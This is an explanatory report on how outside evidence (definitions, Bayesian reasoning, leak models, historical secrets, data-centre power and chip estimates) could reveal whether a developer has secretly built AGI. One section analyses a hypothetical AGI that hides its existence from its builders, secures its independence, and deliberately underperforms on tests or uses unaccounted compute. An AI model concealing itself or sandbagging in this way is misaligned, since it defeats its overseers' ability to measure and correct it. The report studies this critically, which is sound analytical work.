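# How outside evidence could show whether AGI has been built

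## What would it mean for AGI to have been built, and what counts as outside evidence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a narrow system such as a chess engine. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. For a long time only specialists used it, but now the leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that a verdict that one of them has succeeded could move company valuations and trigger or defer regulation.

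If a company builds AGI, its own staff will probably be the first to know. A developer can delay releasing a model to the public and may already be using it internally. Outsiders would have to infer what the model can do without access to it. They would also have to distinguish it from an ordinary unreleased frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far.

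### Definitions of AGI

The working definition of AGI here is a single AI system that can do nearly all non-physical professional work, and learn new work, at the level of a competent professional without human steering. A collection of specialist models that together cover the professions would not qualify, nor would a system that does well because an engineer splits up each job and discards the bad attempts. An outsider would therefore want to see results from the same system in many professions, including some work that was new to it. They would also want a record of what people did to help produce those results, since the results alone don't show this.

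The closest published framework comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system by how well it performs and by how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers, including learning new skills. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people fluent in English. The higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th, and above all humans, and the paper calls the last of these superintelligence.

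Under this scheme, showing that a system falls short is much easier than showing that it qualifies. Testers can deny it a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. A single failure may not be enough, because Morris and colleagues expect the required share of passes to be very high but probably not 100%. Granting the level requires a broad set of tasks and the freedom to add new ones. An outsider who sees only what the developer chooses to show will struggle to do either, since the developer has little reason to show the failures. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong on the list and exactly what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the scheme treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", whereas they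 would distinguish five degrees.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a different bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher bar than matching a competent person, and Morris and colleagues place it at their 99th-percentile level. An outsider could look for direct comparisons between the system and human workers in each occupation, or for firms that replace workers with it. But firms can replace workers only once the system is deployed, and law, ethics or caution may prevent that for years. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. OpenAI has since become less specific about AGI. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone without restating its definition, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*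 (2026) summed up the change as less AGI and more questions of power.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) base their standard on the psychology of human intelligence rather than on economic effects. An AGI must match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each area counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the breakdown by area is still instructive because it shows that GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Anyone can carry out the assessment by hand, so an outsider needs only time with the system. Outsiders can't get that time with an unreleased model, and electricity use or hiring figures are no substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

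A simple average can hide a severe deficit in one area. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for memory storage would score 90% and still be unable to learn a job. This is a good reason not to read 90% as "nearly there", though it is no objection to the 100% line, which allows no deficits. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area at once, on the ground that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole.

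It also matters which people a system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid human comparisons. It proposes its own list of ten faculties, on which a system would be compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Few people in such a sample could do any given professional's job, so a system could beat the median on all ten faculties and still fall well short of the working definition.

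In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how much new ability a system gets out of its built-in knowledge and its experience, over some range of tasks. He rejects performance as the measure because, in his view, skill by itself proves little when a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. An outsider would therefore have to know what the system had seen before the test, and only the developer knows that. To avoid this problem, Chollet proposes tasks that use no language and presuppose only what people are born with, such as a sense of objects and of small numbers. An outsider would still need access to the system to run them. He also denies that general intelligence is "a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks". On his account, the date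 on which AGI is built depends on the threshold and the range of tasks that people choose.

These disagreements change the verdict on whether AGI has been built. Aguilera Briones took the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and assessed it under several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance but did not pass under the levels, the psychological battery or Chollet's measure. The economic definitions were inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates how verdicts can differ but is hardly a measurement. It still suggests that the relevance of outside evidence depends on the definition. A wave of layoffs, for example, bears directly on OpenAI's definition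 but hardly at all on Chollet's.

### Built, recognised, used, declared

Under the working definition, AGI exists once a system has the ability, regardless of what anyone knows or does about it. Four events can therefore happen at different times: someone builds the system, its builders recognise that it is AGI, someone uses it, and someone declares that it is AGI.

It is hard to say when an AGI has been built, because a model works through a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, and they concede that the intelligence credited to the model then depends on the harness. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, goes further and calls it pointless to make claims about what a system achieves from its software alone, without considering its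 hardware and surroundings. A model could finish training in March but not meet the standard for AGI until June, after an engineer writes better memory software.

Nobody can list every task that a general system might manage, as Morris and colleagues observe, and developers do not always anticipate what a new model will be able to do. They may therefore build an AGI and, for a while, think of it as just another good model. They may also mistake a good model for an AGI.

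People can use an AGI without recognising it as one, handing over more and more work without asking what to call the system. They can also recognise it and leave it unused, or restrict what it does. Morris and colleagues expressly allow for a developer that builds an AGI and chooses not to let it act autonomously. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical capability from deployment, and both from any transformation of society that follows.

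Declaration is the least closely tied to the rest, because a company can declare an AGI it does not have or keep quiet about one it does. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports OpenAI's suggestion that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Such a declaration can have financial consequences, since OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to a level of profit. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A history of the term, jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, makes a forecast that seems about right: some company will announce AGI, people will argue over whether it counts, more fiercely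 if the model is only used internally, and the outside world will look basically the same as the day before.

These events also leave different evidence. Building an AGI uses chips and electricity before there is anything to recognise, while using one could produce a mathematical proof or a network break-in. If outsiders could firmly attribute such a result to an AGI, they would know it had been built by the time the result appeared. A lack of results wouldn't rule out an AGI, because it could have been built and left idle.

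### What counts as outside evidence

Outside evidence is anything that people can observe without the developer's private access to the system. Much of it consists of traces, the observable effects of building or using a system, such as power demand, a proof, an intrusion or a change in hiring. It also includes what a developer chooses to publish, though that selection can mislead. If a company tries a thousand problems and publishes only the three it solved, readers will overrate the system. Observers also have to work out which system produced each trace, whose system it was, and how much people helped.

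Sarma and colleagues consider one version of this exercise, in which outsiders infer from indirect signals how far AI has automated AI research. They judge that these inferences would be far less reliable than monitoring inside the laboratories. No trial supports this judgement, and language models drafted most of the report, under human direction and fact-checking. Less reliable evidence can still be informative, and there is a standard way to express how much a given observation is worth.

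### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. It tells an observer how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the observation, and posterior odds are those after it. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio above one favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below one favours the rival. If the ratio is exactly one, the observation is inconclusive, as *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) explains for forensic evidence.

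For example, suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that some company has AGI, and that a certain trace would appear with probability 60% if AGI exists and 5% if it does not. Out of 1,000 such cases, AGI exists in 100, and the trace appears in 60 of those. The trace also appears in 45 of the 900 cases without AGI. AGI therefore exists in 60 of the 105 cases with the trace, or about 57%, and in 40 of the 895 cases without it, or about 4.5%.

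The formula gives the same answer. A missing trace also has a likelihood ratio, here 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 0.42 gives odds of about 0.047, which is a probability of 4.5%. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) uses the same ratio for a detector that returns no signal. It divides one minus the chance of detecting a real target by one minus the chance of a false alarm. Physicists searching for gravitational waves use an equivalent rule, which *Likelihood-ratio ranking of gravitational-wave candidates in a non-Gaussian background* (2012) derives directly as a probability. They divide the likelihood ratio by the sum of that ratio and the prior odds against a signal, which here gives 0.42/(0.42 + 9), or about 4.5%.

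### When a trace is missing

The absence of a trace is stronger evidence against AGI when an AGI would have been more likely to leave that trace. The estimate fell from 10% to 4.5% because the outsider expected an AGI to leave this one 60% of the time. If the outsider had expected it only 10% of the time, its absence would have had a ratio of 0.90/0.95 and lowered the estimate only to 9.5%.

Searches for alien civilisations have the same limit. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) shows that if a survey finds no signal, the average number of signals crossing the Earth cannot be much larger than one divided by the probability of detecting a signal. If that probability is one in a hundred, several dozen undetected signals remain quite possible. The survey can't rule out any number of signals if the probability is zero, however long it runs.

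Several missing traces can be stronger evidence than one that AGI has not been built. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) shows that a run of null results moves the estimate towards zero when the targets are independent. If three traces like the one in the example all fail to appear, and each is independent of the others, the 10% drops to about 0.8%. But traces of AGI are unlikely to be independent. A single decision to keep the system inside the company could remove all three, and their absence would then be about as much evidence as the absence of one.

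*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* also distinguishes the chance of a true positive from the chance that something else produces the same sign. The second chance is the 5% in the example, and it needs as much scrutiny as the 60%. The realistic alternative to the company having AGI is that it has a very strong unreleased model that falls short of AGI. If such a model would leave the trace half the time, the ratio for seeing the trace falls from 12 to 1.2, and seeing it raises the probability of AGI from 10% to no more than 12%.

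Forecasts are a shaky basis for the initial 10%. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Someone who starts at 50% instead and fails to see the trace should still be at about 30%. The other two numbers are also less certain than they look. The 60% can only be a judgement about how an AGI and its owners would behave, because there are no known AGIs from which to count how often they leave a trace.

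Those owners can also lower the 60% figure by suppressing traces. If a developer suppresses half of the traces that would otherwise have appeared, the figure falls to 30%, and a missing trace then lowers the outsider's estimate only from 10% to about 7.6%.

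## Could a developer keep AGI secret?

Whether a developer would try to hide evidence of an AGI depends on what it stands to gain, and its chance of success depends mostly on how many people know about the system and what they do with it. A developer could hide the model altogether, or it could admit to having an unreleased model without revealing how capable it is. The second is much easier, since outsiders already assume that every large developer has something it hasn't released.

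### Reasons to announce an AGI

A company that announced an AGI could expect customers, investment, job applicants and prestige. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that rewards like these help explain why AI companies don't build in secret today. Investors want users and revenue, and OpenAI had a very popular public product when it raised $40 billion in March 2025. People who could earn a decent salary anywhere also like to work on something well known.

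A company that keeps its best model secret can still earn revenue by selling weaker ones, or by using the strong one to compete in a field such as quantitative finance, where a small amount of very good thinking earns a lot of money. Recruitment also matters less once AI systems do much of the work. Fundraising looks harder to manage in secret than either of these, because investors who put in billions will want some idea of what they are paying for. The company could show them the model in private, but that would increase the number of people who know about it.

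### Reasons to keep quiet

The most profitable use of an AGI may be inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, where only the developer has access to a system. It argues that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might speed up its own progress so much that selling access would be worth little by comparison. Keeping the system off the market would also stop competitors from using it. This reasoning is most convincing for a company with a long lead, because one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would give up sales and get little in return.

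A developer may also want to hide from governments. According to a chapter summary on a readers' blog, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* predicts that security concerns will push governments towards nationalising any project that comes close to building a machine far more intelligent than people. International bodies might take control instead, if they were strong enough by then. Either way, the authorities would first have to work out which project had the most potential, so a developer that expects nationalisation has a reason to look ordinary.

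A developer might also keep an AGI secret for fear of theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organisations with a thousand or more staff, which could attack a project's computers while recruiting agents among its employees. Announcing an AGI would tell them where to concentrate their efforts. Safety is a good reason to hold a system back but a weaker reason to hide it, since a company can say that it has built something too dangerous to release.

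The law does little to make a developer disclose that it has built AGI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators require very little disclosure about systems a company uses only internally, and that most obligations begin when the company releases a system to others.

Developers have kept models private for months at a time. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but did not make it publicly available until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. A six-month gap between having a model and releasing it is therefore not unusual. The length of the longest delays can't be determined from these examples, because they all come from what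 companies or their staff later chose to disclose.

### The case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the first AGI to remain secret for some months. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, he guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. He expects leaders to wait longer to announce AGI because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, and to use the system in the meantime to automate their own research. He defines AGI as matching the best human at every cognitive task. This report's working definition sets a much lower bar, so a developer might have less to fear from announcing a system that only just met it.

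He does not expect a company to keep the secret from the White House. If it did and an employee spoke out, the government might close the project. A president who already knew would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor. In this scenario, part of the government would know about the AGI, but the public and most of Congress would not.

Kokotajlo objects to all this because only a few dozen people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy, when outside scientists could bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. He also objects that a tiny group would control something that could help it seize political power. He is no longer persuaded by the obvious reply, that openness helps rivals and hostile states, because he now thinks that rivals will be racing about as hard as they can anyway and that the Chinese government will find out whether or not the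 American public is told. Much of his case depends on that last prediction, because disclosure would do more harm than he allows if Chinese spying turned out to be less effective than he expects.

One of his proposals is that companies promise to publish the best scores of their internal models once those models pass some level of capability. Outsiders could then infer from a company's silence that either no model had reached that level or the company had broken its promise.

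### Three earlier secrets

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found no response, but he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and that the field's leading scientists no longer published in them. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

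Flyorov correctly inferred from the lack of publications that there was an effort to build a bomb, even though the silence had other possible causes, since the war had moved many physicists to subjects such as radar. The silence was informative because the field had been busy before. A fairly small number of specialists created this evidence simply by not publishing, before anyone had built the factories that a bomb would need. Flyorov could learn from it that the effort existed, but nothing about its success, which was still three years away. The same inference would work poorly on AI companies, because they have withheld details of their best models for years for commercial reasons, so their silence is normal whether or not they have built AGI.

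The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and needed enormous plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, yet the public did not learn of it until the United States used the bomb in August 1945. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* describes the project as secret to the public but known to America's adversaries. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed on information about enrichment and the design of the plutonium bomb, mostly for ideological reasons. Several agencies shared responsibility for catching them, and the project needed talent too badly to be selective in hiring. Its leaders also cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. Kokotajlo adds that they feared Congress would cut off funding.

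The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public despite its huge workforce and need for rare materials. It had the help of wartime censorship, though, and most of its workers did not know what they were making. An AI company has no censors, but it can limit what each employee knows. It could hardly hide its largest data centres, but outsiders might not be able to tell what was running inside them. The bomb became public knowledge when it was used, whereas an AGI that spent its first year doing research for its owner would not be revealed in that way.

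Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a much smaller secret for much longer. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis at GCHQ had the idea by 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found ways to make it work in 1973 and 1974. American researchers independently made the same discoveries and published them from 1976 onwards, but GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997. The work took a handful of people and no special materials, and GCHQ made little use of it at the time, so outsiders had almost nothing to notice. But GCHQ could not stop other people from having the same idea. A company with an AGI may likewise be unable to stop close rivals from building their own, though it could still hide that it was first.

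These cases don't give a reliable success rate for secrecy. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give examples of secrets that have never come out, however many there are. Counting only the known cases therefore tends to overestimate how often secrets get out.

### How likely is a leak?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how likely a group's secret is to leak. He applied his model to conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but it can be used for any group with a secret. The model assumes that a single leak from any insider exposes the secret, and it doesn't account for outsiders working it out themselves.

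Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. The probability that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them leaks is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. He then uses the Poisson distribution, a standard description of rare and independent events, in which the probability of no event at all is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the average number. The probability of exposure within t years is therefore

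L = 1 − e^(−φt)

The original paper wrongly used this formula even when the number of insiders changed over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces φt with the integral of φ over the period, which adds up the rate as it changes. The two versions give the same result if the number of insiders is constant.

If 2,000 people know a secret for two years, Grimes's lowest estimate of p, 4.09 in a million per year, gives φ = 0.0081 and a 1.6% probability of exposure. At a hundred times that rate, φ is 0.559 and the probability is 67%. The corrected form also covers cases where the number of insiders grows. If 200 people know in the first year and 2,000 in the second, the hundredfold rate gives 0.079 + 0.559 = 0.638 expected leaks and a 47% probability of exposure. The table applies the formula to other cases, including the highest rate Grimes estimated, 245 in a million.

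| People who know | Period | 4.09 in a million | 245 in a million | 409 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | two years | 1.6% | 54% | 67% |
| 2,000 | six months | 0.4% | 18% | 24% |
| 50 | six months | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The result depends almost entirely on p, and Grimes's lowest value is a poor guide to AI companies. It comes from PRISM, the internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that the programme had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure after six years, and he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders. He knew that far fewer would have been aware of it, but he chose the larger number so that his estimate would favour the people keeping the secret. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would give a rate a hundred times higher, as shown in the last column.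 The low figure is therefore unsuitable for a case in which 2,000 people all know about an AGI.

The NSA also vets its staff, and they can go to prison for talking. AI researchers are mostly ordinary employees who move between rival companies and have friends at the others. Grimes's highest leak rate comes from the scandal over unsound forensic science at the FBI, where he counted about 500 staff over six years. That case may be closer in scale to an AI company, but it provides little evidence of how a researcher with valuable shares and a confidentiality agreement would behave.

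The model has faults of its own. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed one, so the formula would give only an 86% chance of exposure after two years even if every insider were certain to talk within the year. Treating each person's decision as independent gives 80% for the 2,000 insiders at the high rate, instead of 67%. The difference vanishes when leaks are rare. The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the original paper's mathematics was wrong, and asked why anyone's chance of leaking should stay constant over the years. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called Grimes's inputs "completely unsupportable". Grimes concedes that using only exposed secrets may have made his rates too high, but he thinks his other choices more than make up for it.

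The percentages are therefore rough illustrations, but one pattern in the table holds at any plausible rate. A few dozen people could probably keep the secret for half a year, while 2,000 people would run a serious risk of a leak over two years unless they were as discreet as Grimes's most generous figure implies. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no argument from leaks can rule out a secret kept by a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else.

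Large engineering projects normally need to recruit. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI could change this, since a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. A company can monitor everything these workers do, erase their memories and keep them from leaving. It could also use AI to watch its human staff for signs of whistleblowing. Bostrom had similarly observed in *Superintelligence* that human organisations have difficulty keeping trade secrets, whereas the parts of an AI system need not have preferences that conflict with those of the whole. The argument assumes that the AI workers follow instructions. It also doesn't cover the period before the system is good enough to replace people, when many employees would have watched it improve. The post concludes that a secret intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve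 AI, is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

### Would anyone believe a leak?

In Grimes's model, the first leak exposes a secret to everyone. Hagen objects that confessions and leaks often fail to convince experts or the press, and that many secrets need to last only until the people keeping them have got what they wanted. An AI company might need only six months of undisturbed research.

AI companies are also the subject of constant rumours. In September 2023 an anonymous account that had made some accurate predictions posted that AGI "has been achieved internally", apparently referring to OpenAI. About a week later Sam Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was joking. *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay from that month, observes that outsiders could not check such a claim even if he had meant it. Rumours like this would appear fairly often whether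 or not anyone had AGI, so their likelihood ratio is close to one.

A real whistleblower would have the same problem. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical employee tweeting that the company's AI is massively speeding up research, and predicts that many readers would dismiss the tweet as hype. A commenter under the post suggests bringing proof, such as logs of the system doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence. This would be much better evidence because it would be hard to fake in quantity without access to a remarkable system. A commenter also suggests that a company could arrange a steady supply of false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one.

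### The hypothesis of an AGI that hides itself

Some writers suggest that an AGI might hide its own existence, even from its builders. The blogger silverjaanus, in *14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, supposes that a conscious AGI would first secure its independence from any company or government, and that if it did this well, it would leave no traces that people could recognise.

If the hypothesis is stated that strongly, a world with a perfectly hidden AGI looks exactly like a world without AGI, including the false alarms. Every observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, and none can support the hypothesis. It could still be true, but whatever probability someone gives it has to come from something other than these observations.

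Failed searches barely raise the probability of a perfectly hidden AGI, although they make it a larger share of the remaining probability of AGI. Suppose the outsider who gives a 10% chance that AGI exists assigns 9 percentage points to an AGI that could leave the trace and 1 to a perfectly hidden one. The chance of a trace from the detectable kind is still 60%, and the chance of a false alarm is still 5%. If the outsider looks for the trace and doesn't find it, the probability of the detectable AGI falls from 9% to about 4%, while that of the hidden one rises only from 1% to 1.05%. The hidden AGI's share of the remaining probability of AGI grows from a tenth to about a fifth, but only because the detectable kind has become less likely. The odds of a hidden AGI against no AGI stay at 1 to 90, so even if every possible search failed, the hidden AGI's probability could not rise above 1 in 91,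 or about 1.1%.

There are also good reasons to start with a low figure. The system would have to want to hide, start hiding before anyone had measured what it could do, and then avoid every mistake. An AGI under the working definition is as capable as a competent professional, and competent professionals do make mistakes when they try to hide what they have done.

A weaker version of the claim, in which the system hides imperfectly, is worth taking seriously. Such a system might do worse on tests than its other behaviour suggests it should, or use computing power that nobody can account for. People can look for both signs, although the developer is far better placed to do so than outsiders.

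## What can chips, buildings and electricity reveal?

An AI developer can keep quiet about a model, but it still has to train the model somewhere. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can photograph or look up much of this infrastructure and estimate how much computing a developer could do, but finding out what the developer did with that capacity is much harder.

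### Estimating a data centre's capacity

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, but it also has large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

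The cooling units are especially useful because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts count the units in an image and calculate the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

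IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, for an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site listed a flow of cooling water equivalent to about 212 MW.

Permits can also help estimate how much electricity a data centre uses. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and size. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Electricity companies sometimes publish what they supply, but their records can omit a site. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 2, a huge data centre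 in Memphis, Tennessee, gets no power from a utility. It runs on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each installed chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers and networking. They then multiply that number by the speed of each chip to get the site's computing capacity. When the type of chip is unknown, Epoch infers it from what the owner has been buying and assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale.

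Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error, and once led Epoch to estimate an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin. Estimates of the number and type of chips can also be wrong even when the power estimate is right. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a revision in November cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45%, while its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. The revised capacity was equivalent to 53,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit.

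Satellite and aerial images are good for checking what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines when the owner had been offered permits for 15.

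Predicting when a site will be ready is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026. According to Epoch's later figures, it passed that mark between April and June.

### How large a training run could Colossus 2 support?

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2026 Epoch ranked it as the largest operating AI data centre, with about 946 MW of IT power, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. An outsider could use that figure to estimate the largest training run the site could support, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

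FLOP = (site power ÷ power per chip) × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that training achieves. Suppose each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 35% of it. The site would hold about 676,000 chips, and they would perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

The two assumptions about the chips are out of date. They suit the H100 when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, but Colossus 2 has newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) relies on SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the American public. SpaceX lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s, for a total of at least 440,000 chips. Dividing the site's power and peak speed by 440,000 gives values per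 chip that are quite different from the assumed ones.

| | Rough assumptions | Derived from Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.15 kW |
| Number of chips | 676,000 | 440,000 |
| Peak operations per second per chip | 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation | 1.8 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 |

The site has fewer chips than the rough calculation assumed, but they are so much faster that the total is more than three times as large. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about four hours. The higher total assumes 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use, and would be about half as large with 16-bit numbers.

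For a site without such a filing, a power estimate that is 40% too high makes the total 40% too high, because the formula multiplies its terms. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that the power is right to within a factor of 1.4, the length of the run to within 1.4 (64 to 126 days) and the utilisation to within 1.35 (26% to 47%). If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.35, or about 2.6.

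Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. The standard way to combine them is to square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares and take the square root of the sum, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor. That factor is about 1.76, again at 80% confidence, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 6.0 × 10^27 FLOP would therefore have a range of about 3.4 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, which is narrow enough to distinguish a gigantic training run from a large one.

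This range still assumes that one run uses the whole site. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, its rival Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming software. If SpaceXAI had a third of the chips, its largest possible 90-day run there would be 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Images don't show how the chips are divided, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by November, at 1,037 MW. A later version of Epoch AI's database ranks Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW. That capacity would raise the 90-day total for the whole Colossus 2 site to about 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

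### How many chips trained GPT-6 Astra?

The same arithmetic is useful for checking claims in the press. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal reported him as saying that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72 systems". Each system, known as an NVL72, is a rack of servers that holds 72 processors called GPUs, so 100,000 systems would contain 7.2 million GPUs.

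At about 120 kW each, the racks would need 12 GW. The figures in SpaceX's filing imply 137 kW per rack, or nearly 14 GW in total. The 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, but they belong to many companies, so OpenAI can't have used most of that power for one model.

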